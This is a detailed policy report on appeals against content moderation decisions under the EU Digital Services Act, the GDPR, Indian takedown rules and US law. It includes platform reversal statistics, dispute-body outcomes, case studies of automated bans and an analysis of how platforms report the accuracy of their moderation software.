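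Users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints can also lose access to the complaint system. Article 23 requires platforms to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The DSA's preamble limits "manifestly unfounded" to complaints that a layperson could tell, without any real analysis, were baseless. The platform must assess each case individually, considering the share of complaints that were unfounded, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. According to Maynard's *DSA appeals*, YouTube made almost all the suspensions that the largest platforms reported on this ground.

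It is sensible to limit people who flood the system, but the platform applies this limit to complaints about its own decisions. If it keeps misreading someone's posts for the same reason, ten failed appeals could look like abuse when the platform has made the same mistake ten times.

### What counts as supervision

The DSA doesn't define supervision, and platforms could use the word for very different arrangements. In one, a reviewer reads the complaint, looks at the post and decides. In another, software answers the complaints and a supervisor checks only a sample of the answers.

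An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law blog, argues that a formal rule requiring a person to look over every complaint is counterproductive. The argument has some merit, because reviewers tend to defer to software. In a compulsory ten-second check, they might approve the original mistake and make it look like human judgement. These checks would also take time away from difficult complaints.

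But Article 20's requirement applies to the decisions on complaints, and checking only a sample leaves most of those decisions fully automated. The wording fits better with some human judgement in every case, though a reviewer could spend a few seconds on an obvious spam account and ten minutes on a disputed video.

Data protection law has a more developed test for human involvement. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required it to be more than a token gesture. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a 2023 case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic.

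A moderator who can't see the user's explanation, or who lacks the power to restore the post, would probably fail this test. The DSA's requirement of "appropriately qualified" staff should arguably be read the same way, which would also rule out a reviewer who doesn't understand the language of the post.

### Going outside the platform

A user who disagrees with the platform can go to an out-of-court dispute body, with or without making an internal complaint first. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years. Each must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise and pay its members in a way that doesn't depend on who wins.

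The user can also complain to the national regulator under Article 53 or sue at any stage. The routes differ considerably:

| Route | Must a person take part? | Time allowed for a decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Yes, at least as a supervisor | No fixed limit | The platform must reverse a decision that proves unfounded |
| Dispute body | Article 21 doesn't expressly require it | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | Not binding |
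| Complaint to the regulator | Officials handle it | No fixed limit | Can lead to an investigation of the platform, but not to a ruling on the post |
| Court | Yes, a judge | Depends on national procedure | Binding |

Users pay little or nothing to take a case to a dispute body. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. This gives platforms a financial reason to get decisions right before a dispute starts, though a weak one if few users bring disputes.

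Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, guarantees human review. It examines whether a post broke the platform's own terms, but not whether it was illegal. HateAid's cases concerned illegal posts, so it sent only two of them there and took the rest elsewhere. A user who picks the wrong body can therefore get a careful human review that doesn't address their complaint.

Although the rulings aren't binding, platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's sleeping giant is waking up*, a writer from the Appeals Centre argues that platforms must therefore consider whether to implement each ruling, and consistently tell the body and the user what they have done. This reading is plausible, but the Appeals Centre would gain influence if regulators adopted it. Platforms must at least publish the share of rulings they implement.

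Courts can order a platform to restore a post, and users can claim compensation under Article 54 of the DSA for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. But most claims against a removal rest on the user's contract with the platform. In 2021, before the DSA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that parts of Facebook's terms were invalid because they lacked a fair procedure. Facebook had to commit to telling users about a removal, at least afterwards, and about an account suspension in advance. It also had to give reasons, let the user respond and then decide again. For suspensions, this is stricter than Article 17 of the DSA, which allows a platform to restrict an account and give its reasons on the same day.

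### The right not to be judged by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to both the first decision and the complaint. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

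Article 22 of the GDPR covers small platforms too, but only when a decision affects the person seriously enough. Losing an account that brings in most of a shop's customers would probably count, but losing a holiday photo probably wouldn't. A platform can also argue that automated moderation is necessary for its contract with users because it couldn't run the service otherwise.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 that would help platforms make this argument. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Having human reviewers would then no longer be enough to show that a platform didn't need automation.

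Companies may try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited their ability to do this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay debts, and a lender had refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

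The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score by arguing that it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The closest parallel in moderation is a small platform that buys scores from an outside company and removes nearly everything scoring above 0.95. The comparison is looser when a large platform both calculates the score and employs the reviewers. Even then, reviewers who approve almost everything the software recommends may make no difference to the outcome.

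The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. In moderation, a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software wouldn't by itself show that the reviewers were deferring to it.

### The Amsterdam case

In July 2024, the District Court of Amsterdam applied both the DSA and the GDPR to a restriction that X had placed on a user's account without telling him. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, discovered that X had made his account harder to find after he posted about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. X's first replies to his questions didn't explain the restriction.

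In one judgment, the court held that X had broken its contract with Mekić, a paying subscriber, and its duty under the DSA to give reasons. X relied on a term that allowed it to restrict access at its discretion, but the court found the term unfair to consumers. In a separate judgment, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR that significantly affected Mekić, and required X to provide information about it.

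The rulings are important because they apply the law on automated decisions to a demotion, the restriction users are least likely to notice. They also show how much work a user may have to do. Mekić had to detect the demotion, collect evidence of it and bring two sets of proceedings to get an explanation that X should have sent at the start. But these are first-instance rulings about an entire account, and a court might well decide that demoting one post isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

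### Posts removed under a terrorist content order

If a host removes a post because of an order under the EU's terrorist content regulation, the author's main dispute is with the authority that issued the order. The host must tell the author about the removal, but must provide the reasons or a copy of the order only if the author asks. The authority can forbid disclosure for six weeks, and for another six if necessary, for example to protect an investigation. The host must keep the removed material for six months so it can restore the post if a challenge succeeds.

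The author can challenge the order in the courts of the country that issued it. If that country is not the host's own, the author can also ask the host's home authority to examine the order, within 48 hours of being informed of it. Someone in Portugal whose post is removed under a German order could send a reasoned request within two days to the host's home authority, which might be in Ireland, or sue in Germany. Most people would do neither for an amateur video with a few hundred views.

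FRA treats the difficulty of reaching a remedy and the lack of incentive to seek one as separate problems. Better information would make remedies easier to reach, and one promising practice FRA lists is adding details about remedies to PERCI, the Europol platform that authorities use to send orders. But better information would do little for an author who thinks the post isn't worth a lawsuit or who doesn't want to draw the attention of counterterrorism police.

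A post's author can't rely on the host to object instead, since smaller hosts in particular are likely to defer to the authority. Referrals offer even less protection because they lack the safeguards that apply to orders. When a host removes a post after a referral, it acts under its own terms, so the author can complain to the host but has no order to challenge in court.

The regulation provides a simpler route for posts that a host removes under its "specific measures", which are often automated. The author can complain to the host, which must answer within two weeks.

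### India's missing notices

Indian users have had trouble with the first of the five requirements. Authorities there can get a post taken down in two main ways. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act allows blocking on limited grounds and under a set procedure. Under Section 79, an official notifies the platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform risks losing its legal immunity if it leaves the post up. According to Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised framework for takedown notices to online intermediaries*, Section 79 notices long lacked the safeguards of Section 69A, so officials could use them to get around its limits. Amended rules now specify who may issue these notices, but they don't require anyone to inform the user, as Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) points out.

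Without that information, a user may not know whether an official or a classifier was responsible. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi, lost a video about women's political representation and learned neither the reason nor who had asked for the restriction. Kumar had no way to appeal. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 in the same period of 2025.

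The journalist Sachin Gupta was better placed, because X passed on two police notices about his posts, which gave him something specific to check and dispute. Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* reports that Gupta said inspectors had sent the notices, and that senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about it.

In October 2026, the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police superintendent's notice telling Facebook to disable the page of Haryana 24 News Network. The police had said that one of the network's directors, who was accused of extortion, was using the page to intimidate the victim. The court found that only an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general could issue such a notice, Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports. The court also ordered the page restored within 24 hours, according to Mehta,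 in *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'*.

The court went further and read into the rules a duty for authorities to give the user a copy of any notice they send to a platform. The state had argued that the company should first use Facebook's grievance procedure, but the court refused to require this because the company had never received the notice. An appeal to the platform is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the police alleged, and a platform's grievance officer is in a poor position to overrule the police.

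In December 2026, India's IT ministry issued an advisory that calls on platforms to share takedown notices with the affected users and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The court had placed this duty on the authorities. Asking platforms to do it is more practical, since they always know how to reach the account holder. But the advisory doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A, so some users will still not learn why their posts disappeared.

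Neither the ruling nor the advisory gives users a hearing before a post comes down. Both can help a user prepare a court case, and courts have sometimes intervened. In July 2026, the Kerala High Court told Meta to restore the account of the journalist N. Madhavan Kutty, finding that authorities should seek the removal of specific posts instead of blocking a whole account (Thomas, *Social media account can't be blocked because some posts are objectionable*).

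### The United States

No general federal law in the United States gives users a right to notice, reasons or an appeal when a private platform restricts a post. Whether users get any of these depends on the platform's terms, and most large platforms do offer appeals. A user in Ohio may see the same appeal button as a user in Austria, but the platform could withdraw it from the user in Ohio. Suing is difficult because Section 230 protects many moderation decisions and the terms usually give the platform wide discretion.

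Copyright is the main exception. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, to keep its protection from the user's claims, a platform that removes a post after a copyright notice must promptly tell the user. If the user sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the post after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. The platform does not have to judge who is right. The Take It Down Act has no counter-notice procedure, so a person who believes a platform wrongly removed an image must rely on whatever appeal the platform offers.

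In 2021, Texas tried to create a broader right by requiring the largest platforms to explain removals and decide appeals within 14 business days. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to the Texas law and a similar Florida law back to the lower courts without deciding whether either was constitutional. But the majority regarded a platform's selection of posts for its main feed as protected expression. That makes it hard for a state to dictate what a platform must carry, though a state may still be able to pass a law that only requires platforms to explain their choices and consider users' appeals.

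## What happens to appeals in practice?

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

Figures for shorter periods are higher. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35% of the time, a Commission spokesperson said in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up figures from the reports that the largest platforms filed on the EU's new standard template for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the original decisions,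 or 39%.

Each figure covers a different set of services, so the apparent rise may not be a real trend. Marketplaces reverse most of the decisions that sellers contest, perhaps because a seller can correct a listing and then request another review. Without Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon, the reversal rate for late 2025 falls to about 35%, the same as for TikTok and Meta a year earlier.

| Service, second half of 2025 | Complaints | Share reversed | Decisions reversed |
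|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 7.1 million |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 670,000 |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% | 2.0 million |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% | 481,000 |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% | 287,000 |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% | 15,000 |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not published | Not published |
| All that published outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% | 17.7 million |

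Maynard gives rates of 30% to 46% for the large social platforms and far lower rates for YouTube and Snapchat. The overall rate leaves out more than a quarter of the complaints because Google Search published no outcomes. The companies also do their own counting, and they don't all define a complaint the same way.

### From restriction to complaint

Most restrictions never lead to a complaint. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok listed 258.7 million restrictions imposed on its own initiative in its report for the second half of 2025. It decided about six complaints for every 100 of these and reversed fewer than three. But TikTok filed only 169.2 million matching statements of reasons in the EU database, and using that count raises the rate to about nine complaints decided per 100 restrictions.

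Snapchat decided fewer than one complaint for every 100 restrictions. Many posts there disappear within a day, so users may see little point in appealing. These ratios are rough for every platform, because some complaints concern earlier decisions and others come from people who reported a post that stayed up.

TikTok alone decided nearly as many complaints in late 2025 as TikTok and Meta combined had a year earlier. Part of the increase may be because TikTok started counting comments, which also inflated its removal figures.

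Complaints are still few enough for people to read every one, which would be impossible for posts, but doing so would take a good part of a large platform's workforce. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints come to about 84,000 a day. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each and had six productive hours a day, TikTok would need about 700 reviewers on duty. At the time, it had 3,674 moderators for the EU, or about 2,600 on duty on an average day. By the same calculation, YouTube would need about 320 reviewers.

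### Refused in five minutes

On 13 November 2025, YouTube closed an animation channel with 650,000 subscribers for "spam and scam". Its creator, who uses the name Nani Josh and says the videos were original, appealed, and YouTube rejected the appeal about five minutes later. *Convicted in Five Minutes*, by the blogger rawveg, collects this and similar cases from press reports. Other creators had posted screenshots of refusals that arrived within two to five minutes.

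Five days before the channel closed, YouTube's support account told another creator, who had been waiting since 1 October, that people review appeals manually and that this can take time. When complaints about speed grew, YouTube's liaison to creators, Rene Ritchie, praised the support team. But as rawveg points out, the creators doubted only whether anyone on the team had read their appeals.

A finding of spam can rest on how an account behaves or which other accounts it is linked to, and a reviewer could check that in a minute or two. This weakens rawveg's argument that, since nobody can watch hundreds of videos in five minutes, no person made the decision. It is harder to explain how one appeal could reach a reviewer almost at once while another waited more than five weeks. YouTube probably sorts appeals before anyone reads them, and software may well refuse some outright.

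YouTube also stopped processing complaints from many people. In the second half of 2025, it imposed 1,516,915 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, out of 1,654,304 across all the largest platforms, according to Maynard. That was more than one suspension for every five complaints YouTube decided, and more than twice the number of decisions it reversed. All the largest platforms together imposed only 438 suspensions for manifestly unfounded notices.

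There may be an innocent explanation, since a spammer who loses thousands of channels can automatically appeal every closure. But the DSA requires an individual assessment before each suspension, and YouTube's total does not show how many of those assessments a person made.

### Meta's chatbots

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger part in judging accounts and handling appeals, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation. That month Meta flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. A week later, Meta refused her appeal and wrote that she could not request another review.

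The statement that no further review was possible was true only of Meta's own process. A user in the EU can still take a suspension to an out-of-court dispute body, but is unlikely to look for one after reading that statement.

Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Her efforts succeeded only after the *Times* contacted the company. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

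Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that its newer tools make fewer mistakes than people, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about. This does little to answer the complaint about appeals. Someone banned by mistake needs a working appeal whichever tool made the decision, and comparing error rates in first decisions does not measure how well Meta corrects the errors.

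Complaints continued after the older tools' bans. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on Canadian press reports about Jasmine Ault, who lost her accounts in Toronto on 24 September 2026, including one that was 20 years old. Within minutes of appealing, Ault learned that Meta had closed her case and would not accept another appeal. Meta told her only that her Facebook account did not follow its rules.

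Ault then paid $14.99 for a subscription she expected to include human support. She got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached her limit of support interactions. The company did not directly answer The Canadian Press's questions and instead pointed to a blog post about support. Meta has not said why it disabled the accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was wrong. Ault suspects someone tried to hack her, but this is unconfirmed.

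Similar complaints had come in waves in the summer of 2025. Meta permanently disabled the business account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter that Meta treated as child sexual exploitation. Archer appealed within minutes, and Meta rejected the appeal. After ABC News contacted Meta, the company restored the account and apologized for getting the decision wrong. South Korea's communications regulator formally asked Meta to explain such bans.

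Journalists choose striking cases, so these can't show how often appeals fail. But Meta admitted a mistake in Archer's case that her ordinary appeal had not corrected. The cases are also hard to reconcile with Meta's description of its plans, in which it gave appeals against disabled accounts as an example of decisions that people would help make.

Appeals are difficult to handle partly because the person asking for an account back may be trying to steal it. Constantin reports that in May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A support system that restores accounts too readily would give some of them to thieves, which is a reason to check identities carefully and have a person handle doubtful cases.

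Most of these people live outside the EU and have no legal right to a human review of their complaint. The Hansons' case is more awkward for Meta because the DSA bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Meta also faces charges from the Polish consumer authority, UOKiK, that it may be failing to give consumers effective ways to reach it, for example after someone takes over their account (*No such number*, 2026). If UOKiK confirms the charges, it can fine Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

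### A text box and three files

The EU's main case about appeals concerned Meta's apparent failure to let users include explanations and evidence, rather than who reads the appeals. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced that Facebook and Instagram appeared to be breaking the rules on appeals and on reporting illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reported that the Commission also objected to unnecessary steps and "dark patterns", deceptive designs that may confuse or deter people, in the forms for reporting illegal content. RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules* reported that Meta disagreed that it had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA).

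Thirteen months later, Meta settled with the European Commission, which made the company's promises legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 30 November 2026). Meta avoided a fine as a result, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

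Meta will add a text box to its appeal forms and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). People reporting illegal content will reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will no longer have to give a legal explanation, and Meta will drop prompts urging them to consult a lawyer first.

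The text box and attachments could change the outcome of cases that depend on context, such as when a shopkeeper can attach a licence. If appeals succeed more often once the box appears, the increase would suggest how many good explanations Meta had been missing.

None of the changes listed in The Brussels Times determines who reads the explanation a user types into the text box. A language model can process it instead of a person, and a human reviewer with 30 seconds may skip it.

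### The step outside the platform

Very few disputes go beyond the platform's own complaint process. Maynard counted 14,989 submissions to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Some users don't know that these bodies exist. In July 2025, a network of dispute bodies asked TikTok to make its references to them clearer. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but did not reply when the network asked again in December.

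Of the 7,770 disputes decided in that half-year, 6,641 (85.5%) went against the platform. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies had overturned 52% of the decisions in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission.

Maynard suggests two explanations for the high figure. Users may be more likely to take stronger cases further, or platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions. The dispute bodies' records point to a third explanation, which probably accounts for much of the total. Platforms often send these bodies nothing to review, so the user wins by default.

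The clearest evidence comes from Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. If a case is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the content and then rules for one side or the other.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from people and organizations between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were eligible, of which 5,194 concerned Facebook, 4,955 Instagram, 1,738 TikTok and 488 YouTube. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Its earlier *Transparency Report* (2025) covers an overlapping period, from November 2024 to August 2025, when the Centre received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which only about 3,300 were within scope.

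The Centre still doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, which excludes some of the people who most need help. An EU user in Rodney's position, with a hacked account and an accusation of child exploitation, would probably have to try another body or a court. Until March 2026 the Centre didn't accept disputes about demotions or warning screens either, so its results for the year contain almost no evidence about the restrictions that users find hardest to notice.

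### Winning by default

The Centre issued 10,285 decisions in those twelve months. After reviewing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 (72%) were default decisions, which the Centre may issue in the user's favour if the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days.

The Centre issues a default decision without seeing the post, so the decision doesn't show that the platform made a mistake. Even a user who had published an obvious threat would win. Users won 88% of all decisions, including defaults, but only 59% of those in which the Centre could examine the content.

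| Dispute about | Eligible disputes | Decisions by default | Cases with content reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | More than 5,000 | Nearly all | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | About 2,000 | About two-thirds | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | Nearly 5,000 | About a third | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre needs platforms' cooperation most when the content is no longer online. If a post is still up, the Centre can follow the link the user supplied and judge the post without the platform's help. It can't do that for a removed post, and a suspension may be based on a post the user has never been able to identify.

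In suspension disputes, the Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, although the user has supplied all the information they agreed was necessary, or they send only the short bio from the user's profile. In other cases they argue that a ban for repeated violations falls outside Article 21, which the Centre says is wrong. Meta received more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram and sent the content in fewer than 100 of them.

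Roughly 5,000 of the default decisions must therefore concern suspensions. If those cases resembled the few that the Centre reviewed, Meta and the other platforms would have won about two-thirds of them. But platforms may find it easiest to supply the content when the violation is clear, which would make their suspensions look better justified in the reviewed cases than they are overall. Fewer than 150 cases were reviewed, too few to tell whether this happened.

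Platforms also have little reason to avoid losing this way. A platform that ignores the Centre's request must pay the fee for the case, but it can leave the account suspended because the ruling isn't binding. The user gets a decision in their favour, but it contains no reasoning about the post that they could use to show the platform what it got wrong. The Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

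### What the reviewed cases contain

The 59% average mainly reflects disputes about posts that platforms left up, which make up about three-quarters of the reviewed cases. More than 1,000 of those disputes came from three organizations that campaign against hate speech or promote diversity in the media, and the Centre overturned the platform in 68% of them. The 52% figure is more relevant to someone who wants a removed post back, but it can't be applied to removals in general because it covers only people who were confident enough to bring a dispute.

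Overturn rates varied a good deal by rule. Among removed posts, the Centre overturned 65% of decisions about restricted goods and services, 48% of those about nudity and sexual activity, and 45% of those about hate speech. Among posts left up, it overturned 80% of decisions about fraud and scams, although there were only 45 of these, and 75% of those about violence and crime. The rates for posts left up were much lower for misinformation (31%) and harassment (37%).

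The rate for hate speech left online was 70%, ranging from 58% on YouTube to 83% on TikTok. Platforms handled Slovak posts particularly badly. The Slovak association digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that had never been assessed. This is consistent with platforms having few moderators for smaller EU languages, although digiQ presumably chose clear examples.

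The Centre took between two weeks and three months to reach a decision, and 65 days on average. In December 2025, a photographer from Czechia brought a dispute about a nude picture that Facebook had removed even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

### Whether platforms obey

Platforms don't consistently tell the Centre whether they carry out its decisions, so it cannot publish an overall compliance rate. The three organizations' disputes led to roughly 700 rulings that a post should come down, but the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms followed. In the other cases, platforms either rejected the ruling or did not respond.

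In March 2026, the Centre ruled that TikTok should not have left up a video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The video was still online in mid-April. Several racist comments about Black footballers also stayed on Instagram after the Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it reviewed from one match. TikTok did comply in a Romanian suspension case, after the Centre found that the user's post was not hate speech and recommended removing the strike.

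User Rights, a dispute settlement body based in Berlin, handled 8,749 cases in 2025 and found 4,281 of them inadmissible, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Two of the five writers work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice.

User Rights ruled against the platform in 84.4% of concluded cases. As at the Appeals Centre, missing information explains much of this. In cases about restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those decisions favored the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time.

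TikTok handled nearly 90% of the content in line with User Rights' decisions, but Meta only about 13%. These figures overstate compliance because they include rulings that confirmed what the platform had already done. Of the users who complained about TikTok, 69% got what they asked for, compared with 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta's platforms. A user's chance of a remedy may therefore depend more on the platform than on the strength of the case.

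Many disputes end before User Rights rules on them. It first sends the user's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this point in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some of these users had presumably been right from the start and only needed someone at the platform to read their explanation. A smaller body, CEAH, recorded the same outcome in 16 of 165 cases.

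Meta created its Oversight Board to review a small number of significant cases. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, unlike those of the dispute bodies. The board also makes policy recommendations, which Meta can decline. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

The Board takes too few cases to help most people who appeal. It may still matter to those who lose their accounts, since it has agreed to examine, for the first time, Meta's approach to disabling accounts. A recommendation on what evidence Meta must keep and show could help thousands of users whose cases the dispute bodies now decide without seeing any evidence.

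## How often are automated decisions wrong, and what do the published figures prove?

Platforms reversed 39% of the automated moderation decisions that users contested in the second half of 2025. For the same six months, most of the large social media platforms reported that their software was right more than 90% of the time. Both figures can be true, because users contest only a small, unrepresentative sample of decisions. But the companies produced both figures themselves, so neither is an independent measurement of how often the software is wrong.

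Trujillo and colleagues collected the accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported. The last column of this table, calculated from the other three, gives the share of tested items that must have broken a rule if all three figures describe the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
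| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Less than 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

YouTube's figures for user content show that moderation software can score high on accuracy while missing nearly all violations. At those rates, if the software judged a million items, about 10,800 would break a rule, and it would remove 16 of these, along with two or three harmless items. It would still judge 98.92% of the items correctly, the same score as a program that never removed anything.

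Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% for the same reason. If 5,000 of a million posts break the rules, its software misses 2,400 of them but still classifies about 99.7% of the million posts correctly.

YouTube may count a violation as missed whenever software didn't remove it alone, even if a reviewer removed it later, so a recall of 0.15% doesn't necessarily mean that almost every violation stays on the site. Trujillo and colleagues think the contrast with the near-perfect recall for advertisements raises questions about how to interpret either number.

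The formula behind the last column is

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 + recall ÷ precision − 2 × recall).

TikTok's three figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items it tested were violations. TikTok removes roughly 0.5% of uploads worldwide, so it can't have tested the software on ordinary uploads. It may have used posts that had already been flagged. A recall of 94% on such posts doesn't show how many violations went unflagged. Facebook's 52% may be more informative, even though it looks much worse, because the posts it tested seem to have been closer to what people actually publish.

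Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same posts. With the precision and recall it reported, accuracy would be about 90% or higher whatever share of posts broke the rules, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different countries or rules.

### What the law asks platforms to measure

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The reporting template that took effect in July 2025 lists accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", and platforms must explain how they calculated them. But the rules don't specify what data platforms must use for the calculations.

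*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) describes several ways a platform can report its accuracy. It can have reviewers re-judge a random sample of removals, which is expensive. It can count every decision as correct unless a user got it overturned, which costs almost nothing because the records already exist. It could also describe its accuracy in words rather than figures.

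The choice of method can change the measured precision a great deal. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and users get 20 restored. Precision would be 90% based on a careful second review of all the removals, but 98% based on complaint records. If the platform had rejected half of those 20 appeals, the figure based on complaint records would rise to 99%, even though the software had made the same mistakes.

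Before the new template applied, Meta used reversed decisions to gauge how often its automation was wrong. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, which is the share of automated actions from the first half of 2025 that the company had reversed by the end of July. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, since "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

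Facebook reported a precision of 96% for the next half-year, which is roughly 100% minus a 4% overturn rate. That may be a coincidence, but if Facebook calculated precision this way, the reported figure would improve whenever Meta turned down more appeals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The EU figures for an overlapping period imply lower error rates, about one in 25 on Facebook and one in 33 on Instagram.

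The worldwide figures cover all removals, including those that people decided, while the EU template covers only automatic ones. The gap could mean that people make more of the mistakes, perhaps because they tend to get the harder cases. It could also arise because the worldwide figures include many languages and countries that the EU reports leave out.

Meta also put the mistakes at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. These are the same mistakes as in the one-in-ten figure, but measured as a share of all posts instead of removals. The company counted hundreds of billions of posts in that quarter. If there were 200 billion, it could have wrongly removed almost 200 million in three months and still been under 0.1%.

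### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Reversal rates depend heavily on who appeals. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wronged authors appeal, and so do 5% of the others, for a total of 95 appeals. If reviewers judge all of them correctly, they restore 50 posts, and the reversal rate is 53%. If all 1,000 authors appealed, reviewers would restore 100 posts and the rate would be 10%, even though the software made the same number of errors.

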